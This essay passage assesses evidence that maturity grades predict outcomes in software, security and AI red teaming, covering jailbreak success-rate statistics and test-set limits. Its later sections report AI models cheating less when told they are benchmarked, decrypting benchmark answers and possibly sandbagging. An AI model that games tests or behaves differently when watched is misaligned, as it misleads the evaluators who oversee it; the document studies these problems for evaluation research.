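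The organizations chose these goals themselves and reported their own figures from before and after. Appraisal teams then checked the results, which makes it harder to invent figures, but they had no say in how ambitious the goals were. A company that cut its defects by 6 percent could therefore meet its goal of 5 percent, while one that cut them by 40 percent missed its goal of 50 percent.

The appraisal procedure also accounts for some of the success. The Institute says appraisal teams must see and corroborate performance improvements, particularly for the higher maturity levels. An organization with no improvements to show therefore has good reason to postpone its appraisal, and the figures include only organizations with approved appraisals.

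Reducing defect density was the most common goal. The average reduction was 22 percent and the median was 18 percent, though the average is given as about 28 percent elsewhere in the same report. The Institute excluded the largest tenth of the improvements as outliers, which lowers these averages.

A 22 percent reduction would be worth having, but the data can't show how much of it came from CMMI. Companies tend to set goals for whatever has gone badly. After an unusually buggy release, the next one will probably be better even if the company changes nothing. Tools also improved for everyone between 2020 and 2025, and the Institute has no comparison group of companies that never used CMMI.

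The Institute's data can't show how high and low levels compare. Level 3 accounted for 75 percent of appraisals in 2025 and level 5 for 24 percent, which leaves 1 percent for all the others. The Institute gives a single success rate for all levels together, so a buyer can't tell whether organizations at level 5 did better than those at level 3. The population is also narrow in some ways, since China accounts for 79 percent of the organizations and nearly 90 percent of the appraisals covered units with fewer than 100 people. Harter and colleagues found the smallest benefits on small projects, although a small unit can work on a large project.

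The Institute itself writes that people who focus only on compliance typically assume good performance will follow, and that this is "typically NOT true." It presents the goals and results as a way to move CMMI from compliance toward performance. But 24,000 appraisals without a comparison group are weaker evidence that levels predict failures than the records of one division that passed through several levels.

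### How few maturity models anyone has validated

Few other maturity models have been studied as much as the CMM and CMMI. In *A Review of Methods for Evaluation of Maturity Models for Process Improvement*, Li Helgesson, Höst and Weyns searched two databases and a journal for evaluations of maturity models and sorted them by how demanding they were. In the least demanding kind, people examine a model on paper, and they are often its designers. In a more demanding kind, outside practitioners give their opinions in interviews, surveys or simulated exercises. In the most demanding kind, an organization uses the model in a real attempt to improve.

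For most maturity models, Li Helgesson and colleagues found too little data to judge effectiveness. Even the most demanding kind of evaluation does not require counting failures, since an organization can try out a model and report only that its staff found it helpful.

In May 2026, CMMI Institute announced that it would soon release an Artificial Intelligence Maturity Model, with AI-specific material in nearly half of CMMI's practices. The institute cites expert review and "remarkably positive" early feedback from pilots. Like the feedback that Dotan and colleagues gathered on their model, this does not show that a model's ratings predict outcomes.

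Alshareef et al. (2025), in *A measurement framework to assess software maturity models*, cite a review of 409 articles on maturity models published between 1973 and 2017. Only 12 of the articles (3 percent) dealt with validated models. Even fewer models may have good evidence of predictive validity, because Alshareef et al. count surveys, interviews and focus groups as robust validation. They consider CMMI and SPICE proven by their extensive use in industry, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of defects.

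To help organizations avoid poor maturity models, Alshareef et al. devised a scheme that scores a model on its basic information, structure, assessment method and support for users. The models they tested scored between 83.3 and 93.2 percent. They validated the scheme through expert reviews and case studies, but did not check whether organizations that follow a high-scoring model deliver software with fewer defects.

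## Evidence on security maturity scores, vulnerabilities and breaches

Software security is closer to AI red teaming than ordinary software development is, because security testers also try to make systems fail. Evidence linking better security grades to fewer breaches would therefore be more relevant to red teaming than the CMM defect studies. BSIMM, whose assessors have recorded companies' security activities since 2008, is the obvious place to look for it.

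### What the BSIMM data contain

*Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 322 BSIMM assessments of 211 companies over 12 years. Each took about a month of a consultant's time and involved around 20 interviews with the company's software security group and people whose work the group affects. The assessors recorded which of 121 activities the company had in place. Two of the four authors had done such assessments.

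The BSIMM dataset lists each company's traits, such as its industry and number of developers, and the security activities found at each assessment. It doesn't include breaches or vulnerabilities in the companies' products, so it can't show whether companies that do more of these activities have fewer of them. It also has no companies without a software security group, because BSIMM requires participants to have one.

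The researchers signed nondisclosure agreements and can't release the assessment data, so outsiders can't easily match it with public records of breaches.

Weir and colleagues found that 12 of the 43 activities that development teams carry out appeared in more than half of the assessments since 2015. Companies also tended to adopt these 12 before the others. The researchers thought it reasonable to deduce that the 12 were likely to be the most cost-effective and valuable.

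An activity's popularity is some evidence of its value, since companies have a reason to stop paying for things that don't work. But companies also adopt activities because they are cheap, required by a regulator or used by competitors. One of the 12 activities, turning compliance rules into software requirements, may be popular mainly because the rules exist. Companies dropped another of the 12, basing tests on security requirements, between assessments more often than any activity but one.

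Weir and colleagues' explanation for the rarity of prevention also undercuts their inference. Only two of the 12 activities prevent flaws, while the other ten detect or respond to them. The researchers suggest that prevention is hard to justify to managers because its future benefit is unknown, but they add that academic research has proved it more cost-effective. If so, the most popular activities aren't the most cost-effective.

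Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) makes a similar inference and compares it to *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*, a self-help book about what successful people have in common. Successful people also share many habits that have nothing to do with their success, such as brushing their teeth. To find out which activities help, a researcher would also need to check how many companies with poor security do the same things. This would be difficult for the most popular activities. Weir and colleagues found basic network security in 89 percent of recent assessments, which leaves few companies without it for comparison.

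BSIMM's creators have usually claimed less. In *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 8*, McGraw, Migues and West call it "a measuring stick for software security" and recommend using it to compare a company's program with others. In *Building Security in Maturity Model Expands for Cloud Era*, Kerner (2018) reports that McGraw had no hard statistics linking BSIMM to fewer breaches but thought a link was likely. McGraw told him that nobody can measure software security directly, so BSIMM measures activities and its creators "work on the hypothesis that these activities actually lead to more secure software."

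BSIMM scores tend to rise when companies are reassessed. According to TechBeacon, 29 of the 36 companies with at least two assessments by the eighth edition had improved, and scores were up by a third on average. Their security may have improved too, but a company could also raise its score by working through the published list of activities. Jeff Williams, a co-founder of the security vendor Contrast Security, told TechBeacon he saw "no evidence" that companies following BSIMM were markedly better at tracking their software and managing its risks. He offered no data, and his company sells a different approach to software security.

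Black Duck's announcement of the latest edition, BSIMM16, likewise covers what companies do rather than breaches or vulnerabilities. Black Duck (2026) reported that nearly 30 percent more organizations were producing inventories of their software's components, and that automated checks of infrastructure security had risen by more than 50 percent. Black Duck still calls the report a measuring stick, but it also says in a blog post about the new edition that BSIMM focuses on "what's proven to work", which adoption figures can't show.

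### How a better program can look worse

Adding vulnerability counts to the BSIMM data wouldn't settle the matter because of detection bias. Companies that look harder find more flaws, so their products appear worse. If two companies each release a product with 50 flaws, and one finds most of them while the other finds few, the first company's product will appear worse even though both have the same number of flaws.

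| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws at the start | 50 | 50 |
| Found | 40 | 10 |
| Fixed | 36 | 9 |
| Known but not fixed | 4 | 1 |
| Never found | 10 | 40 |
| Total left in the product | 14 | 41 |

B's customers are using a product with almost three times as many flaws as A's, but a buyer couldn't tell this from the findings. A has four times as many findings as B and four times as many known flaws still open, so both counts make A look worse. The share of findings fixed is 90 percent for both. The totals in the last row would show the difference, but in practice nobody knows them, because they include flaws that nobody has found.

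Waiting for outsiders to find the remaining flaws works only if they look equally hard at both products. If A's product is popular and hardly anyone uses B's, outsiders might find half of A's 14 remaining flaws but only a tenth of B's 41. That would be seven flaws for A and about four for B, so A would again look worse.

Software can have far more vulnerabilities than public catalogs list. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that used five detection techniques on OpenMRS, a medical records system, and found 1,047 vulnerabilities. The main public catalog listed 11 for OpenMRS at the time.

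### Two studies of open-source software

Zahan and colleagues used data that doesn't depend on interviews. It came from the OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool that examines software projects on GitHub. The tool scores a project from 0 to 10 on each of 18 practices, such as reviewing each change before accepting it. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to practices whose absence is riskier. The Scorecard has no levels, but it resembles a maturity model because it grades a project mainly by its practices.

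The researchers compared these scores with the number of publicly reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 reusable software packages from npm and PyPI, large public collections for JavaScript and Python. Three statistical models based on individual practices explained between 9 and 12 percent of the variation in vulnerability counts. A fourth did slightly worse than guessing the average for every package. When the researchers used the overall score instead, each additional point was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, although they had expected higher scores to go with fewer vulnerabilities.

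Several features of the study could have produced this result even if the practices work:

- Every package in the study had at least one reported vulnerability. The researchers had scores for almost 960,000 packages but left out all the others, so they couldn't see whether good practices help a package avoid vulnerabilities altogether.
- The packages averaged 72 million downloads. Popular software attracts more attackers and researchers, who find more flaws.
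- The Scorecard looked at the previous 90 days of a project's activity, while the vulnerabilities could date from any time in its life. A project that improved its practices after a series of embarrassing flaws would have a high score and a long record.
- On some checks, the tool gave full marks to projects that didn't use the feature it was checking.

The researchers also removed four packages as outliers, because they had 488 vulnerabilities between them while the rest averaged about two each. Removing outliers is reasonable when fitting a line to data, but someone choosing software would particularly want a grade to identify those four.

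Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, tried to fix these problems with a much larger study, and got the opposite result.

| | Zahan and colleagues | Zahan and Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 2,422 from npm and PyPI | 146,951 from npm |
| Selection | Only packages with a reported vulnerability | Packages with and without vulnerabilities |
| Vulnerabilities counted | All those ever reported in the package | Those open at the time of the study, in the project or in software it depends on |
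| Adjustments | None for popularity or size | Age, size, downloads, contributions and number of direct dependencies |
| Matching | None | High scorers paired with similar low scorers |
| Result | Higher scores, more reported vulnerabilities | Higher scores, fewer open vulnerabilities |

To make the comparison fairer, Zahan and Williams used the five traits they adjusted for to estimate how likely each project was to score above the median. They then paired projects that scored above the median with projects that didn't but had a similar estimated likelihood of doing so. A large, popular project was therefore compared mostly with others like it.

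Both results can be right. A project may have a long history of reported vulnerabilities but few open ones if its developers fix them promptly. The later study also counted flaws in a project's dependencies, the outside software it uses, and a project can often remove those flaws by installing a newer version. Projects with higher scores updated their dependencies sooner.

However, the later result may be partly circular. One of the Scorecard's 18 checks gives a project 10 if it has no open vulnerabilities and 0 if it has ten or more. Zahan and Williams describe the overall score as an average of all 18 checks and don't mention excluding this one. If it was included, a project with many open vulnerabilities would have a lower score for that reason alone.

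The effect could be large. On a typical npm project, only about ten of the checks produce a usable result. Under the Scorecard's weights, the vulnerability check would then make up 13 percent of the overall score, so a project could lose 1.3 points by having ten open vulnerabilities instead of none. About 90 percent of the projects scored 3.6 or lower, so a difference of 1.3 points could easily move a project across the median.

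The size of the improvement is also unclear. Zahan and Williams interpret their main result, a coefficient of -1.4, as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each additional point. In the kind of model they used, that coefficient normally means the expected count falls by about three-quarters with each point, which would be a drop of about 30 for a project with 40 open vulnerabilities.

The researchers also compared projects on one practice at a time, which avoids the overlap between the score and the result. Active maintenance, rules that protect the main version of the code from unapproved changes, and declaring a license (the legal terms on which others may use the software) were each associated with fewer open vulnerabilities. A license can't remove a security flaw, but developers who remember to include one are probably careful in other ways. The same could be true of developers who adopt any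 practice the Scorecard can detect.

Code review, however, was associated with more open vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams suggest that reviewers detect flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed. Such detection bias may well explain the association, but the study didn't test for it. Without a test, any result could be read in a practice's favor, with fewer vulnerabilities taken as proof that it works and more as proof that it finds them.

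### Conflicting results on repair times

A security program should also get known flaws fixed quickly. Zahan and Williams measured how long projects kept using vulnerable versions of their software dependencies after fixed versions came out. The average delay was almost 1,100 days. Only about 22,000 of the projects had usable data, partly because many had no dependencies with known vulnerabilities.

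An ordinary regression linked higher scores to shorter delays, but the matched comparison found delays about 75 days longer at projects with higher scores. When the researchers split the projects into groups, higher scores went with faster repairs at projects that were newer, larger, more popular or had more contributors, and with slower repairs at older and smaller projects.

Zahan and Williams think the practices may create extra work that small teams struggle to handle. That is plausible, since a rule that someone else must approve every change can delay a two-person project when one person is away. But the researchers couldn't measure the developers' skill or resources, which might explain the difference just as well. They also observed each project's practices at only one time, so they couldn't tell whether the practices came before the faster or slower repairs.

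### Evidence from breaches

Vulnerability counts are only a rough guide to harm, because attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, cite an estimate that around 5 percent are ever exploited. Breaches and insurance claims are closer to what a buyer or regulator wants to prevent.

Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson studied 2,386 healthcare organizations and separated security investments made before an incident from those made in response to one. According to Weir and colleagues, this study and a later one found that investing beforehand was associated with lower rates of security failure and a longer time until the next breach.

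Angst and colleagues found that US hospitals with more security technology did not have fewer breaches. This may not conflict with Kwon and Johnson's finding, because Angst and colleagues counted technologies, while Kwon and Johnson looked at when organizations invested. A hospital that buys encryption because its managers want to protect patients may use it better than one that buys it after a scandal.

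Investing only after a breach may also be a sign that an organization's security was already weak, so it might have more breaches whatever it buys. Weir and colleagues also mention a mathematical model in which responding to attacks can work about as well as investing beforehand, as long as the defender learns from all past attacks and doesn't overreact to the latest one.

Neither healthcare study tested maturity grades, but they suggest that a grade should reflect why and when an organization adopted a practice, which a list of current practices doesn't show.

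Cisco, which sells networking and security products, surveyed 4,800 security, privacy and IT professionals in 25 countries. Respondents reported which of 25 security practices their organizations followed and how well their programs were meeting 11 goals. As with DORA's survey of software teams, the same people reported both, which weakens the evidence. The survey also didn't follow organizations over time, as Weir and colleagues note.

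### What insurers and security companies have found

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies that compared security measures with harm at real organizations. An earlier academic review had concluded that the evidence couldn't show which measures reduce harm. Woods and Seymour could say more, mainly because they included 11 industry studies, some of which used data on incidents and losses that never became public.

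They were wary of studies that didn't examine real attacks. One such study tested Cyber Essentials, a set of basic security controls that the UK government requires for some contracts. The researchers invented four companies and picked 200 known vulnerabilities at random, of which 137 could have affected at least one of the companies. The controls would have stopped or reduced the danger from 98.5 percent of those 137. But the researchers assumed that companies install updates on time, and real attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random. A maturity model tested only on hypothetical cases could look just as impressive.

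In the field studies, security outcomes depended heavily on a company's size. In a study of web hosting providers, the number of internet addresses and domains a provider managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse, such as phishing sites on its servers. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue was the best predictor of cyber insurance claims.

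Large companies are also more likely to have a security department that writes policies and keeps records. If a researcher compared maturity grades with breaches and ignored company size, higher grades might appear to cause breaches. The researcher could also wrongly conclude that a small company's poor program works, because such a company may go years without a breach when few people attack it.

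Among the things companies can change more easily, the most effective was reducing the number of ways into their systems, for example by switching off services they don't need. Installing security updates quickly came second. The table gives some of the insurer and broker figures that Woods and Seymour collected.

| Source of the data | What the company did or had | Difference in insurance claims |
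|---|---|---|
| Marsh, an insurance broker | Removed unnecessary ways into its systems ("hardening") | 5.58 times less likely to claim |
| Coalition, a cyber insurer | Used software its maker no longer supported | 3.69 times more likely to claim |
| Coalition | Left at least one critical vulnerability unresolved | 33 percent more likely to claim |

Insurance claims are less distorted than vulnerability counts by how hard a company looks for problems, because a claim involves an actual loss. But claims data is incomplete, since insurers can sometimes deal with an incident before it becomes a formal claim, and companies without insurance don't appear at all.

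### Commercial interests and careful companies

The companies that published these figures have something to sell. Some security vendors sell the products or scores they evaluate, and a vendor would probably not publish a finding that its product made no difference. Insurers and brokers want to attract customers, but insurers also have a strong reason to learn which customers will cost them money, so their research isn't just advertising. Woods and Seymour say that white papers from the security industry "predominantly consist of marketing material", and that the industry reports they used were inconsistent about giving sample sizes.

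Even in an honest study, a control can look effective because careful companies are more likely to use it. Marsh tested each control separately, without adjusting for the others. A company that hardens its systems probably also updates its software and keeps backups, so those practices may explain some of the 5.58-fold difference. Companies may also exaggerate in a security questionnaire if they expect the answers to affect their insurance.

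A study by the security firms Arete and Cyentia shows how misleading such comparisons can be. It looked at multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. Among organizations attacked with ransomware, 69 percent of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't restore locked files, but Woods and Seymour suggest that organizations with it had more mature security in general, which also helped them recover.

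This may offer some support for maturity models. If many good practices tend to occur together, a grade that summarizes them might identify well-run organizations even if some of the practices do little by themselves, at least until organizations start adopting practices only to raise their grade.

### Full deployment and overall scores

Multi-factor authentication also shows why a yes/no question can be a poor measure of a good practice. Microsoft found that it reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99 percent. Yet when Marsh compared 11 controls across whole organizations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer claims. One possible reason is that Marsh's customers face more capable attackers. Woods and Seymour think some of the benefit could also disappear when an organization rolls out multi-factor authentication unevenly.

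A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a company has 1,000 email accounts, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being broken into over a year, and multi-factor authentication reduces that chance by 99 percent. If every account has it, attackers have about a 10 percent chance of getting into at least one. If 50 accounts don't have it, the chance is about 45 percent. In either case, the company could truthfully tell an insurer that it uses multi-factor authentication.

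BSIMM's data suggest that penetration testing has the same problem. Most companies could claim to use outside testers, but far fewer gave them the information needed for a thorough search. Weir and colleagues found that 86 percent of assessments since 2015 recorded the use of external penetration testers, but only 21 percent recorded that testers received and used all the available information about the software, and 13 percent recorded a deep analysis by external testers.

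Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organization implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. They doubt that requiring specific controls by law would reduce risk much, and would rather help organizations manage the controls they have. This is a reason for a grading scheme to measure what share of systems a control covers and how quickly updates reach them.

An overall score sometimes predicts better than specific controls do. Marsh and the security ratings company BitSight compared BitSight's measurements with cyber insurance claims from November 2018 to June 2021. BitSight's overall security score was the best predictor, followed by the speed of installing updates. This can happen because an overall score draws on more information and is less affected by an unusual result on any single measure.

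BitSight sells this score, so it had an interest in the outcome. The score also differs from a maturity level because BitSight scans companies' systems from the outside. A scan can show whether a company has installed an update, while a maturity appraisal may show only that the company has a policy of installing updates. Scans miss most of what happens inside a company, but they don't depend on what its staff tell an interviewer.

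None of the studies here tested both a maturity level and a measure of actual deployment on the same companies. The best evidence for an overall score is for one based largely on the observed condition of systems, and without such a comparison, that evidence can't be used to support a level based on interviews and documents.

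## How AI red teaming differs from software process improvement

The software studies mostly dealt with defects that testers could define, reproduce and remove by changing the code. An AI red team may have to argue about what counts as a failure, may see it only once in a thousand attempts, and may never be sure that a fix has removed it. These differences mostly weaken the case for applying software maturity grades to red teaming, but a few make records and retests more valuable than they were in software.

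### Deciding what counts as a failure

A wrong total in accounting software is a defect, but a tester who gets a chatbot to discuss an election campaign may not know whether the chatbot has done anything wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreaking studies seldom set out precise criteria for success. They reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from one large study and thought that many were harmless, including a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts on political activities, only one asked for something that clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The original study had nevertheless reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

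A red team with excellent procedures may achieve little if nobody has decided what the model should refuse. Similarly, higher CMM levels did little to make development defects less severe when software requirements were ambiguous.

The line between harmful and legitimate requests is clearer in some subjects than in others. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask for help with a biological weapon, but plenty of people have innocent reasons to ask about elections. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that misuse may be easier to defend against when requests have few legitimate uses. A developer could therefore deserve a high grade for one subject and a low grade for another, and a single maturity level would hide the difference.

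CSET proposes that a developer could narrowly restrict what a model may do, instead of listing everything it may not do, and have the red team test that boundary. This would work better for a hospital's appointment chatbot than for a general assistant. In either case, an appraiser can check whether the developer wrote down its criteria before testing began, which is a limited but useful check.

### Failures that occur once in a thousand attempts

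Ordinary software usually fails the same way each time someone repeats the same steps, but a language model can refuse a request 999 times and then comply. If a behavior has probability p of occurring on each independent attempt, the chance of missing it in n attempts is (1 - p)^n. A red team that makes a request 100 times therefore has about a 90 percent chance (0.999^100) of missing a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. If people then make the same request a million times, the model will comply about 1,000 times.

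*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to published test sets. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets Kaur examined has 2,100. The table shows the chance of missing a failure completely.

| How often the failure occurs | 100 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
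| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 59% | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 81% | 37% |

A clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence against a failure that occurs once in 100 attempts, but almost no evidence against one that occurs once in 10,000. Kaur wants developers to state this limit openly. After 520 clean attempts, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174, which is more informative than saying testers saw no harmful replies.

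These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Test sets tend to contain many versions of the same few requests, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. By Kaur's rough correction, 520 prompts in groups of 25 similar ones may be worth only about 150 independent prompts, even if the correlation within each group is weak. By the same reasoning, an expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run only one trial, and a second would need a different expert to start from scratch.

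Skilled testers can beat these odds because they don't pick prompts at random. Kaur gives the example of a team that would break 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If this team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. But if a team would also break 90 percent of acceptable models, its failure to break a model would be no evidence of whether that model is unsafe.

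A developer can measure its red team's skill by testing the team on a model with a known flaw. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, a clean record from a famous red team looks the same as one from a weak team. A grade based on clean records would have little value for rare failures, and a grade based on practices would do no better unless it included this measurement.

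### Fixes that work on one wording

A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can usually show that the fault is gone. Training an AI model to refuse a harmful request makes it less likely to comply, but compliance remains possible. Kaur calculates that a team would need about 3,700 prompts before a fix and another 3,700 after it to have an 80 percent chance of confirming that the fix cut the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

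The fix may also depend on how a request is worded. Suppose testers report 50 prompts that make a chatbot reveal patient data, and the developer trains the model to refuse all 50. If new wordings of the same requests worked 20 percent of the time before the training and 15 percent after, the developer has closed every finding but removed only a quarter of the risk. Kaur calls refusing particular wordings "behavioral safety" and reliably avoiding the harm itself "structural safety". Published attacks that get past refusals by rephrasing requests suggest that a model can have behavioral safety without much structural safety.

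Sinha and colleagues note that over a decade of research on inputs that fool image classifiers has led to little progress on preventing them. Cybersecurity has a few problems like this. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, so companies block known attacks and add other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording an unfixable weakness as a class, with each attack as a separate entry within it. A manager could then see that ten closed findings all belong to one weakness that remains open.

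Average time to fix, which the handbook chapter *Continuous Red Teaming* uses to distinguish its levels, is therefore a poor measure for AI. A developer could cut it to a day by blocking the exact prompts testers reported. A more revealing measure would be whether the team retests with wordings the developer hasn't seen. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also calls on organizations to verify that a fix hasn't created new problems, and considers red teaming merely performative if nobody tracks findings through to that point. The case for grading process is stronger here than it was in software, because an AI developer that skips the retest has much less reason than a software developer to believe its fix worked.

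### Models and attackers that change within months

The division in the CMM study had twenty years to rise from level 1 to level 5. The two models that the UK institute's testers broke in ten minutes and seven hours were released six months apart. Attackers also improve. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) said that each time defenders had made progress over the previous two years, his team had devised more sophisticated attacks. He expected this to continue wherever attackers are determined.

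An annual appraisal could describe tests of a model that the developer has already replaced, against attacks that are no longer the most dangerous. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) say in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that red teaming has to be cyclical, especially when an application's structure changes. By the same reasoning, a grade should lapse when the developer releases a very different system, even if the certificate has not expired.

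In theory, rapid change hurts performance grades more than process grades. A developer that routinely adds newly discovered attacks to its test set could keep doing so for its next model, but its test results apply only to the model it tested. A rubric that names particular attacks will go out of date quickly, while one that measures how soon new attacks enter the tests should last longer. However, nobody has shown that AI red teams with better processes adapt faster.

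### Models that recognize a test

Ordinary software doesn't behave better during a test unless someone programs it to, as Volkswagen did with the emissions controls on its diesel cars. AI models can do so without being programmed to. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the setting was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

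*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. It examined six models on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

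These findings may be compatible. The sentence that peralice added told the model that it was being benchmarked and roughly what the benchmark measured. If a model's behavior depends more on what it thinks a test is for than on knowing it is being tested, it could look safer in one test and more dangerous in another. A buyer then couldn't correct for the effect by marking down every test result.

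Other findings from 2026 suggest that the problem is spreading:

- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much.
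- Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognized a test of web research and decrypted the answers.
- Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that awareness of tests in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of US models.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, would be even more serious. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute said that it had not caught a model sandbagging unprompted during testing, although some could do it on request. Its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task.

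Test recognition undermines performance grades directly. It also affects process grades, because a red team can follow every procedure and still study behavior that users won't see. Comparing tests with real use partly addresses this problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and real use, and adversarial audits, each with its own weaknesses. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its tests and real use. A maturity model could reasonably give credit for that, though a small developer with few users would struggle to do it.

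### What AI red teams do now

A maturity model must be built from good practices, but CSET's workshop found no agreed ones for AI red teaming. The surveys published since mostly describe what is missing.

Sinha and colleagues, led by researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, use an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported the preparatory stage in which a cyber red team agrees on goals and rules with the system's owner, and none reported scanning the system or analyzing or exploiting its ordinary software vulnerabilities. The cyber papers covered more of these stages, but none reported an attack on an AI component. Papers show what researchers choose to write up, so company teams may well do more.

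The gap matters because an attacker will use whichever part of a system is weakest. Sinha and colleagues point out that components that are safe individually can become vulnerable in combination. A model might handle patient data properly while the software around it sends the data to the wrong user. They want AI red teams to adopt the procedures of cyber red teams, including formal rules of engagement. Their opponents argue that AI is different enough, and changing quickly enough, that borrowed structure would stifle progress. The same objection applies to maturity models, which could reward teams for following today's procedures when they need to invent better ones.

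*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* finds the same narrow focus on the model. Most testing is in English, and most employees who do it have little training in linguistics, law or ethics. Companies also tend to test systems they have already built. The paper proposes starting much earlier, when a red team could still ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and continuing through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired. A team that is brilliant at jailbreaks might deserve the top grade under the narrow definition of red teaming, but it would cover only a small part of the job under this broader one. An appraiser has to choose a definition before grading anyone, and the field hasn't agreed on one.

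Srivastava and colleagues reviewed research on automated red teaming. In one study they describe, the performance of protective filters varied drastically with the style of attack. Another, based on 100 AI products, concluded that automation increases coverage but human oversight remains indispensable. A rubric that gave points for automated testing alone could therefore favor teams that run many similar attacks.

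CSET recommends several improvements:

- Test whole applications, including the other services they exchange data with.
- Test the model with and without its safeguards, so that people can see how much the safeguards contribute.
- Release a system to a small group first, to learn how real users behave.
- Have a standards body such as NIST collect and publish best practices.

CSET also suggests making developers liable for harm, which would give them a reason to test well, but acknowledges that harm from AI is hard to measure. Its recommendations are sensible, and an appraiser could check most of them. But they came from discussion among experts, and CSET offers no evidence that developers who follow them release safer systems.

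### Why attack success rates rarely compare

A buyer cannot reliably compare attack success rates that are based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89 percent for one attack method and 31 percent for another. The study's researchers had generated 392 replies to each harmful request for the first method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but had generated only one reply per request for the second.

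If a request works on one try in 100, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is 1 - 0.99^392, or 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to an older model 50 times each, and 83 percent of the requests produced at least one reply judged harmful. The most successful jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had a success rate of 88 percent, although the two studies used different judges.

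Suppose two developers have equally vulnerable models, and every prompt in their tests has a 1 percent chance of success per try. Developer A tries each prompt once and reports a success rate of 1 percent. Developer B tries each prompt 100 times and counts it as a success if it works at least once. B reports 63 percent and appears far worse because it tested more thoroughly.

A buyer can't convert one rate into the other without the results for each prompt, which developers rarely publish. An average of 1 percent might also mean that one prompt in 100 works every time and the other 99 never do. Repeating the prompts 100 times would then leave the rate at 1 percent.

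A second problem is that developers test with different prompts. A developer that uses mild requests will get different results from one that uses dangerous ones, even if the models are identical. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a banking chatbot, which needs prompts about banking, so comparing its success rate with that of an unrelated application would be misleading. They add that a rate is specific to one session and may not be reproducible, so they suggest averaging several runs. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct for poorly chosen prompts.

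Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the test sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This may not be a fault, because the sets are meant to imitate attackers, not ordinary users. But no large public collection of real attacks exists, so nobody can say how well the sets do that.

The judge that decides whether a reply is harmful can also distort the comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems give harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each system's replies correctly. The table shows the calculation for 100 replies.

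| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful replies that the judge catches | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags | 8 | 15 |
| Correct judgments | 80 | 80 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

B looks considerably less safe although the systems are equally dangerous. This can happen in practice. In tests of one attack, the judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. So besides using the same judge for every developer, someone has to check the judge's errors on each developer's model.

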